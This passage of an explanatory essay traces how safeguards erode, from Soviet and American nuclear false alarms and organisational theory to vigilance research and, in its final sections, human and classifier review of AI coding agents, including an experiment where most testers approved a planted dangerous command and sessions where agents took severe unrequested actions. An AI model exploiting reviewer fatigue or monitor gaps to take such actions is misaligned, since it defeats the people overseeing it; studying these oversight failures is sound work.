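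That left the number of missiles. Superiors had repeatedly told Petrov that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five. This was sensible, but it relied on an assumption about American plans, and the weather happened to produce only five reports. The sun, the satellite and the missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, and each report probably came from a different patch of cloud. Forden thinks that if the glare had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake.

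Petrov also had unusually good reason to distrust the computer. He was an engineer who mostly worked on improving the system's software, and the Soviet military had put the system into service before it was fully ready. An officer who knew the system only from its manual might have decided differently. Even Petrov found the decision hard, and the Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* quotes him as saying that his legs were unsteady and his hands trembled.

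Accounts differ on what Petrov did with the warning. Forden writes that he refused to pass it to his superiors. Russia Matters says that the alerts went to the General Staff automatically and that Petrov's task was to say whether they were genuine. Forden and colleagues think automatic transmission is possible because Petrov recalled the staff phoning him for more information, and his recollection makes this version somewhat more likely. In that version, Petrov did his job by giving an unwelcome answer, whereas withholding the warning would have meant taking a decision that belonged to his superiors. Wellerstein takes the second view and includes Petrov among officers who disregarded regulations to avoid escalation. He calls such acts ad hoc and "not to be relied upon".

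It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war. The early-warning command, the General Staff and the political leadership would still have had to believe a confirmed warning. The National Security Archive describes Soviet nuclear strategy as largely undocumented. Soviet officials seem to have ruled out launching on warning at first because their warning systems weren't good enough, but by the early 1980s they seem to have had some ability to launch under attack. Forden suggests that commanders might not have wanted to start a war because of a warning from a new, unfamiliar system.

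Petrov's commander praised him at first. Investigators then pressed him on why he had not written down events as they happened, and Petrov believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system its designers had rushed. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to watch the American missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections. This gave later officers an independent check Petrov had lacked.

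### What Major Hering asked

Petrov's job at least included deciding whether a warning was true. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to join a Minuteman crew, asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles had come "from a sane president". The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. It held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer, and Hering replied that he did need to know because he was a human being.

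Wellerstein argues that Hering's offence was questioning orders, rather than suggesting that a president might be unfit. If crews began to question orders, the threat to retaliate would lose its credibility. He notes that drills teach crews to carry out an order quickly but do not teach them to question it.

Hering's question exposed the difference between authenticating an order and judging it. Crews authenticate an order by matching codes, which takes seconds and gives a definite answer. To judge the order, they would need to know what had happened in the world, what advice the president had received, and what state the president was in, none of which is in the launch message.

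Refusing a valid order counts as a failure under the screening of crews, the voting rule and Strategic Command's measure of reliability, and General Kehler expected senior leaders to settle any legal doubts first. Military law requires everyone to refuse a plainly illegal order, but people can hardly do so if they can't see what would make the order illegal. There is no good evidence that anyone ever meant Minuteman crews to assess a president's decision, so there was no such safeguard to erode.

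For the same reason, Petrov is a poor model for what a launch crew might do. He had a screen, some knowledge of how the satellites failed, and a superior to tell. A Minuteman officer would have only a string of codes, and the codes would match. Anything else the crew knew might even mislead them. According to Forden, Minuteman crews received the false warnings in both November 1979 and June 1980. If a president had believed either alarm and ordered a launch, the crews would probably have seen the order as the natural next step.

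### A false alarm that a person sent

In Hawaii on 13 January 2018, the error came from a person. At 8:07 a.m., during a drill, an officer at the state's Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to phones across the islands, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and saying that this was not a drill. A Federal Communications Commission investigation found that a supervisor had run an unannounced exercise at the change of shift. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also, by mistake, the words "this is not a drill". The officer said that he had heard only the second part and believed the attack was real.

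The software prompted him to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, and he did. Nobody else had to agree. The prompt could prevent an accidental click but not a sincere mistake, because someone who believed the alert was right would confirm it. Colleagues in the same room understood that they were in an exercise, so requiring a second person's approval would have had a good chance of stopping the alert.

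State officials learned from the military within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert, and the correction took 38 minutes to reach phones. The agency then began requiring two people to send an alert. There was a human in the loop in Hawaii, as there had been in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But the officers in those earlier cases could check sensors and debate the warning with other command posts before doing anything irreversible, while the officer in Hawaii had a confirmation button.

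### How much can a perfect record prove?

Duty officers dealt with possible attacks far more often than the famous cases suggest. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences held to assess signs of a possible threat to North America in 1979, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four warnings in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. All the warnings turned out to be harmless, and nobody overreacted disastrously.

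This is encouraging, but four is a small sample. If each threat assessment conference had a one-in-four chance of ending in disaster, all four would still end safely about a third of the time. The sample is also biased, because people can only study the false alarms that civilisation survived.

A more basic problem is that every warning was false. An officer who dismissed each one without looking at a single sensor would have had the same perfect record, so the outcomes alone can't show whether the human check was working or had become a formality. The record of what officers did in those minutes is better evidence. It shows that they consulted the satellites and radars in 1979 and 1980, but not how they would have handled a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same officers could have recognised an attack that began amid stray data, and they described "an air of confusion"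 in June 1980 even after everyone had agreed that the warning was false. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

The circumstances were also favourable. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980 the Soviets launched four submarine missiles in an exercise, and the projected path of one was unusual enough to cause a threat assessment conference. Comparing satellite and radar data could not have settled that case, because the missiles were real and somebody had to judge where they were going.

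Departures from procedure are just as hard to judge by their results. The duty officer in October 1979 decided not to make a call that the rules required. The deputy at Minot also decided against a required call, which was to ring back the woman who had warned him about the pylon. Both were confident that nothing was wrong. The duty officer had noticed that a second radar, which would have detected a real missile, showed nothing. The deputy had looked at another schedule and a whiteboard, which contained the same mistake he was trying to check for.

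## Which organisational mechanisms strip a safeguard of its purpose?

The deputy at Minot did try to check, and most of the people who let other safeguards weaken had reasons that made sense to them. Sociologists, engineers and political scientists have developed theories of how organisations lead competent people to let safeguards fail. They mostly studied government offices, spacecraft, ferries and building sites, so their theories fit some nuclear cases better than others.

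### Rules that become the goal

An organisation that depends on reliable behaviour can teach its members to respect the rules too much. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Merton (1957) explained how this happens, using an argument he first published in 1940. A bureaucracy needs officials who respond predictably, so it demands strict devotion to regulations. The officials come to see the rules as absolute and lose sight of their purposes. They then struggle to adapt when something happens that the rule-makers did not foresee. As a result, the same habits that generally make the organisation efficient can cause it to fail in particular cases.

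Merton described a "displacement of goals", in which people transfer their loyalty from the aim of a rule to its details. He thought this happened because organisations, to be sure of enough discipline, instil a stronger attachment to the rules than the work needs, much as an engineer adds a safety margin. Careers add to the effect, because officials who can expect steady promotion and a pension have good reason to be timid. One of Merton's examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had travelled on an American ship to a base called Little America, but American officials held up his citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

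Similarly, in June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off under a standard procedure after NORAD had ruled out an attack. In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), Merton described the extreme case, in which people forget the original purpose and follow the prescribed conduct almost obsessively. His theory plausibly explains why people keep following steps after the reasons for them are gone, though he supported it with illustrations rather than measurements. It doesn't explain Minot, where people neglected the rules.

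Outsiders' expectations can also keep a procedure in place. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) observed that modern societies share ideas about what a properly run organisation should have, such as a personnel office or a safety department. They called these ideas myths because people take their value for granted and seldom test it. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive. But the structures may get in the way of the daily work. Organisations therefore tend to decouple the two, keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see while people do the work in whatever way suits it. Members avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and trust each other's good faith instead.

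American custody of nuclear weapons in Europe fits this theory closely. Guards and signed agreements satisfied the Atomic Energy Act while allied units kept armed aircraft ready, and General Norstad objected to independent inspections. A safeguard can be a formality and still help the organisation by reassuring Congress or the public, so people inside have little reason to think it is broken. The theory doesn't require anyone to be cynical, and Pentagon officials may well have believed their own argument about possession.

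### Practice that leaves the rule behind

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept departures from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong, while its members believe they are being careful. Her 1996 book concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

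Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After some early flights, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rings, which the design did not allow for. They reported the damage as a risk, studied it, tried a fix and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one of the fixes, a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra sealant. The shuttle's return from its next flight then became evidence for accepting similar or slightly worse damage the next time.

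On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned about the cold. By then a flight could go ahead unless somebody showed it was too dangerous, and the engineers didn't have enough data to do so. In a passage in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan calls what happened "an incremental descent into poor judgment". She did not think anyone had knowingly gambled. Poor communication between the layers of NASA's administration, which she calls structural secrecy, made it worse. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, describes her finding the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had got used to foam from the fuel tank hitting the wing.

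According to Blair, Minuteman crews slept on alert for years without incident. This is an imperfect nuclear example, because NASA's engineers repeatedly analysed the damaged O-rings and persuaded themselves to accept them, while for years nobody seems to have analysed the crews' sleeping at all.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) deals with this less deliberate kind of change. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Snook, an army officer and organisational scholar, attributed the accident to practical drift, in which local working practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

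In Snook's account, planners begin by writing rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. In ordinary times the units work mostly apart, and the full rules seem excessive. Each unit adjusts them to its own tasks, usually sensibly, and the adjustments seem justified as years pass without incident. When the units later do depend on each other, each assumes the others still follow the original rules. The helicopters over Iraq were using a radio frequency and an identification code meant for flights outside the zone, so the fighter pilots could neither talk to them nor identify them electronically. Controllers on a radar aircraft had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not intervene.

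Snook emphasises what local units did. Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident* attributes the same shootdown to inadequate control at each level of the organisation, which puts more of the responsibility on the people who should have noticed the units' practices diverging. Both explanations fit the munitions squadron at Minot, which worked from unofficial slides and whose officers allowed it.

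*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers a reason why such changes tend to go in one direction. Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the economic boundary fails financially, one that crosses the workload boundary asks more of its people than they will accept, and one that crosses the safety boundary risks an accident. People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers press them to cut costs and they want to save themselves effort, and both pressures push them towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while somebody keeps them up.

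Having several layers of protection hides the erosion, because skipping one check usually has no visible effect and so nobody learns from it. The danger of skipping a check then depends on whether people in other departments have skipped theirs, which nobody can see from where they work. Rasmussen expected layered defences to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. Before the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, people in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to make their own work more cost-effective, and their decisions together created the conditions for the accident.

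The successive payload checks at Minot degenerated in much this way. Armed forces don't face bankruptcy, but the need to launch quickly seems to have put similar pressure on commanders, and each loosening of custody in Europe saved some time. Rasmussen's model describes this process but doesn't measure it. He drew it from disasters such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl, and a sample of disasters can't show how many organisations approach the boundary and then turn back.

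### Rules that stay put while things change around them

A safeguard can also weaken while everybody follows it. Political scientists have described how this happens to laws and public programmes. In 2004, Jacob Hacker used the word "drift" for rules that stay the same while changing circumstances alter their effects. (In practical drift, behaviour changes.) His main example was American social policy, where programmes kept most of their formal rules but protected families less and less as jobs and family life became less secure. People who are content with the weaker effect only have to block any decision to change the rules. In 2005, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described a related process called conversion, in which people keep a rule but use it for a new purpose, often by relying on vague wording.

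The president's sole authority went through both changes. Missiles took away the time for reflection on which Truman's safeguard relied, and officials came to justify the rule by the need for speed. An inspector looking only for violations would have found none. It is less clear whether anyone wanted this result. Hacker's theory gives opponents of change an important role, but sole authority can survive without them because keeping it requires no decision.

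Streeck and Thelen also described layering, in which people add new rules without removing the old ones. Layering can produce what Rae and colleagues in 2018 called safety clutter, meaning procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues summarise three ways it builds up. Organisations duplicate activities that serve the same function. They apply rules outside the setting that needs them, for example by making office staff follow the protocols for dangerous field work. And they specify simple precautions in so much detail that they become a burden. Clutter accumulates because tasks are easier to add than to remove, and because organisations add them after accidents but have few occasions to review them.

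Raheemy and colleagues ran three focus groups with experienced safety practitioners and visited 11 construction sites. One supervisor described a crew hearing about the same heat hazard in three meetings on the same day, for the same task. A safety coordinator said that nobody had touched some documents "for quite a while", although people still distributed them. Many of these requirements had begun as reasonable responses to real problems. The researchers recorded what people on site said and did, but did not test whether the activities those people disliked prevented injuries. They also acknowledge that a direct causal link between clutter and serious accidents needs more evidence.

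Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, go further and argue that what organisations do to manage safety is primarily a performance, which may or may not help prevent injuries. This is close to Meyer and Rowan's argument about legitimacy. The announced inspections at Minot were also partly a performance.

Removing steps that seem redundant also carries a danger. The serial-number signatures that the Air Force dropped for bomber weapons had been a real check, though they must have looked like duplication on paper.

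### How organisations lose the reason

To remove a step safely, someone has to know what it is for, and organisations can lose that knowledge quickly. The best-documented loss in the American nuclear programme concerns a material rather than a procedure. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76 warhead, which submarines carry on Trident missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and then closed the plant, at least partly because the material is extremely hazardous, according to Godsberg's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*. In 2000 officials decided to produce it again to refurbish the warheads.

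Engineers no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. The GAO reported in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads, had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left, according to Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed*. Engineers came up with a tentative process in March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that the agency made Fogbank a top priority that September and needed another year and $69 million to find a method that worked.

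Los Alamos National Laboratory published the explanation in its weapons journal in 2009. The original ingredients had contained an impurity that Fogbank needed, and modern purification removed it. Nobody had recorded this, apparently because the people who first made Fogbank hadn't known the impurity mattered. Better records of the steps would therefore not have been enough.

Commentators disagree about how much the episode proves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the GAO's report as evidence that poor planning and management did at least as much damage as the loss of trained people. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that engineers recovered the process once the government made it a priority, and that officials had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue for building new warheads. Both groups campaign against new weapons, but engineers did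 recover the process, which shows that lost technical knowledge can be regained.

The reason for a safeguard may be harder to recover than the lost method for making Fogbank, a material used in US nuclear warheads. Engineers learned that something was missing when the remade Fogbank failed a test. When a safeguard loses the feature that made it work, there is no such sign until the failure it guarded against occurs.

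Secrecy adds to the effect of staff turnover because fewer people know the reason for a procedure to begin with. That reason can be lost when a few people retire, and colleagues who might have spotted a mistaken assumption never hear of it. Merton noted that bureaucracies almost completely avoid public discussion of their techniques, partly to keep information from hostile groups, and nuclear organisations have an unusually strong case for doing so. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now describes preserving knowledge and protecting it through classification as parts of the same effort, although classification limits who can benefit from the preserved knowledge.

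### Can a second checker make things worse?

After a check fails, the usual remedy is to add another, which looks very effective on paper. If two people check independently and each misses 10% of errors, both miss the same error only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints an example in which the political scientist Jonathan Bendor makes the same calculation for a car with two separate brake circuits.

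Unlike duplicate brake circuits, people who share a task can become less careful because each expects the other to catch mistakes. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear false alarms, raised this objection to redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about calls for more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He called the effect social shirking. If two checkers relax and each misses 40% of errors, together they miss 16%, which is worse than one careful checker who misses 10%. The pair does worse than the single checker whenever each of them misses more than about 32%.

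Two checkers may also fail for the same reason, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. Suppose each misses 10% of errors, and half of those misses come from a faulty document they both use. Together they miss about 5.3% of errors, rather than the 1% they would miss if their failures were independent. A third checker using the same document would reduce this only to about 5%. The whiteboard at Minot was such a document.

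Extra protection can also encourage people to take more risk, and Sagan thought this explained Challenger better than Vaughan's account did. Each booster joint had a second O-ring as a backup. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol had supported a postponement, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, although the cold made both rings less resilient. Sagan objected that Vaughan shows people following the rules that night but doesn't adequately explain why they didn't ask for more time or protest harder. Vaughan's explanation of why the engineers needed so much evidence to stop a launch can be combined with Sagan's explanation of what reassured the managers when that evidence was missing.

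How much harm shirking does depends heavily on the numbers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried a gentler assumption, in which each addition leaves everyone with 85%, or 95%, of their previous effectiveness. The chance that at least one guard does the job then works out as follows:

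| Number of guards | Everyone loses 15 points per addition | Everyone keeps 85% per addition | Everyone keeps 95% per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, security collapses at six guards. Bunn found this implausible because many sites employ far more than six, and the people who run them evidently think the extra guards are worth having. Even in Sagan's version, a second guard helps. A lone guard misses 25% of the time. With two guards, each misses 40% of the time, as in the example of the relaxed checkers, but both miss together only 16% of the time. Adding a second checker is therefore most likely to backfire where the first was very careful when working alone.

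Bunn also pointed to effects in the opposite direction. Guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, and a very small force may have too few people for a two-person rule. He stressed that no public data showed how strong any of these effects were. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's three hypotheses in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two, including common-mode error, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. In *Redundancy in Designs* (2006), the engineer Yellman complained that an earlier article in the same journal, probably Sagan's, had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

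The nuclear record doesn't settle whether people check less carefully when others are checking too. At Minot each group trusted the one before it, which looks like shirking, but nobody can say whether any of them would have been more careful as the only check. The ground crew at Barksdale, a further check in the same chain, did find the warheads.

### Drift or adaptation?

People who look for decline in an old organisation usually find it, and theorists have argued for decades about how much to expect. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Adding safety devices to such a system makes it more complex and may create new ways for it to fail.

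A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous operations for years with very few serious failures. These became known as high-reliability organisations. Their leaders gave safety a high priority, trained people constantly and built in backups. Authority could move to whoever knew most about a problem, so even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing. Members also reported small mistakes and learned from them. If the group's findings are right, good management can hold off the erosion of safeguards for decades.

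Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided more with Perrow. He found many near misses, and organisations that often hid their mistakes or drew comforting lessons from them. But he also wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military had "performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected". In the Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson likewise says that past NC3 systems were highly reliable and safe, but she doubts that this will last if designers keep adding complexity.

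Perrow and the Berkeley group can both cite the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as evidence. Small faults set off reactions that nobody had foreseen, as Perrow would expect, but officers then caught the errors and the Strategic Air Command tightened its rules, much as the Berkeley group would. In a near miss, one barrier fails and another holds, so the number of near misses can't by itself show which theory is right.

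Feaver describes nuclear command as developing by trial and error, so many changes that look like erosion may be improvements. Departures from written procedure are also weak evidence of erosion. Rasmussen wrote that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants who want to strike can do so by working to rule.

Evidence of how a change happened helps to distinguish adaptation from erosion. If the change was an adaptation, someone who knew which failure the old step prevented should have considered what would prevent it afterwards. The Strategic Air Command did this, at least in part, when it removed the enable codes from the launch centres before letting one officer sleep. There is no sign that anyone at Minot did so before the squadron began to rely on slides. It also matters whether the people who depended on the safeguard knew about the change. McNamara did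 not know that Minuteman crews could unlock their own missiles, so he could not have asked for another protection.

The direction of many small changes over time also helps show what is driving them. People who are adapting to experience should sometimes add work as well as remove it, whereas Rasmussen's pressures would produce changes that nearly all save time or effort. The fairest period to examine is one without an accident or an outside inquiry, since these often force an organisation to tighten its rules whatever it was doing before. Almost all the changes to custody in Europe between 1957 and 1960 allowed faster reaction, until the Joint Committee's visit.

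The most direct evidence is whether the safeguard, or its replacement, still catches the failure. Unannounced tests can show this, especially if the same kind of test has been run for many years on ordinary crews rather than the best ones. Two weapons handlers failed such a test at Minot in June 2007, two months before the flight. This evidence should count for more than a well-documented decision, because officials can think a change through and still be wrong. The Air Force had a reason for no longer requiring signatures by serial number, and anyone who read the file would have seen the decision as adaptation.

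## How well can a person check a machine that is usually right?

Watching a reliable machine for a rare mistake is hard even for people who have time, know what the check is for and want to do it well. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mostly about industrial process control. She argued that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operators' remaining job is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

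Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for years may be a novice again. They will also have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and needs a better operator than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but nobody has that time in an emergency. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had gained their skills by running the plants by hand, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills.

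Monitoring a machine is also difficult. Managers traditionally kept operators attentive by making them write readings in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Judging a computer's decisions is harder still. The computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is also unclear whose judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called checking such decisions "an impossible task". She also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

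### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Experiments show people getting worse at this kind of work, but they don't show that it is impossible. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the research began in 1943, when Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews what followed. Mackworth's volunteers watched or listened for brief, occasional signals, and after the first half hour they detected clearly fewer of them. A telephone call, a half-hour break or news of how they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect.

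Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted in the 1960s, distinguishes between how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise and how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one. Some early experiments found that people could detect signals as well as before but had become more reluctant to report them. Others found that the ability itself had dropped. Klein and Feltmate add that an observer who daydreams for part of the watch would produce results that look like a mixture of the two. A supervisor might persuade a reluctant observer to report doubtful cases, but that won't help if the observer isn't looking.

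In those experiments the signal soon disappeared. A radiologist or a baggage screener can look at an image for longer, but rarity still causes misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage search in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when half did. Real targets can be even rarer. Screening finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity doesn't explain all of those misses, because real tumours and weapons are also hard to see.

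*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Individual experiments had found that making targets rare could raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. Overall, when targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the published average may be too high.

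When bad items are rare, it can be reasonable for a reviewer to demand more evidence before rejecting one. Suppose the reviewer's impressions of good and bad items follow two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, and the reviewer wants to be right as often as possible. If half of all items are bad, the best threshold misses 16% of the bad ones. If only 1% are bad, the best threshold misses 90% of them, even though the reviewer is just as able to tell good items from bad. The reviewer then hardly ever rejects a good item but misses most of the bad ones, which is sensible only if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm.

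Feedback can make this worse. Telling Mackworth's volunteers how they were doing helped them stay alert, but Caruso and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets shifted their threshold further when they learned the result after every item, which was nearly always that no target had been there. A reviewer whose approvals keep turning out well gets much the same feedback.

Another recent experiment suggests that people miss rare targets because their attention wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and half of them for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses of the 60 people whose data they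 kept, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the rare-target group. The experimenters gave no feedback on accuracy, so the result doesn't rule out a shift in threshold when people do get feedback.

The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of attempts, which included making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and this also produced more false alarms. The failure of paired searching is another reason to doubt that a second checker will make a tedious check reliable.

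### One error in 10,000

In most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and very few experiments went below 1%. A good automated system may be wrong far less often. If one item in 10,000 is wrong and a reviewer sees 50 items a day, an error appears about once every 200 working days, and more than a third of reviewers would encounter none in that time. The table compares three reviewers doing this job over a long period.

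| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Good items wrongly rejected | Items approved | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0% | None | 100% | 99.99% |
| Catches half the errors | 50% | None | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| Catches most errors but is cautious | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 99.89% | 99.90% |

The reviewer who catches nine errors in ten has the lowest accuracy, because errors are so rare that a few unnecessary rejections outnumber the errors caught. A manager who ranked staff by accuracy would prefer the one who approves everything without reading it. The manager therefore cannot tell from approval and accuracy rates whether anyone is checking.

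Counting the errors that reviewers catch would be better, but one reviewer would take about 2,000 working days to encounter ten errors, and someone else would have to find the ones the reviewer missed. The record of the American warning officers of 1979 and 1980 has a similar weakness, because every warning they dismissed was false. An experimenter can avoid the problem by planting an error and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

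### Reviewing what an AI has written

Besides missing errors because they are rare, people may give too much weight to the machine's answer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2024 experiment by Kahn and Michael Horowitz, 9,000 people in nine countries did an identification task with advice from a human or an AI. A little familiarity with AI may be riskier than none, because people with the least experience of it were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little showed automation bias. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

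The most detailed recent evidence comes from software development, where many programmers now supervise coding agents, AI systems that write code and take other actions such as running commands. On shared projects, an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it becomes part of the software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over about seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Over the same span, they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code.

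The pull requests were not getting smaller, and reviewers had not simply become more lenient, because approval of human programmers' work in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They argue that people with justified trust would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly. That isn't obviously right, because someone with good grounds for trust has less need to inspect, and better code leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the year, so their figures fit both growing carelessness and improving agents. Even at the end, most of the reviews stopped short of approval, usually by leaving only comments.

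*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

They also cite work by Balepur and colleagues, in which students who used coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. This is evidence of people failing to build a skill rather than of experts losing one, and it resembles the concern Bainbridge reported about operators who had never run a plant by hand. It matters for oversight because reviewing code takes skill. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents. More than half said that understanding and reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount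 agents produce. Bainbridge had seen the same difficulty with computers that decide faster than an operator can follow.

### May I run this command?

A coding agent can do harm that never shows in the code it delivers, such as deleting files or sending a password to the wrong place. Many agents therefore ask the user to approve or refuse commands before running them, sometimes hundreds of times in a session.

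Claude Code, a widely used agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks users to approve commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%, which the company took as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex. The figure alone can't show that, because most of the commands were probably harmless and an attentive user would have approved them too.

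Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Even early in a session, only about 17% refused, and the rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the people who had clicked through 50 requests may also have been less careful.

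The company gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, a separate AI check that blocks actions it judges risky. The classifier blocked 937 of them and let 116 through. People had caught six of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if they and the classifier had failed independently. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These testers were not working on their own projects, and a mistake would have had little consequence for them, so people may guard their own systems more carefully than the 13.6% suggests. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users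 had chosen which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

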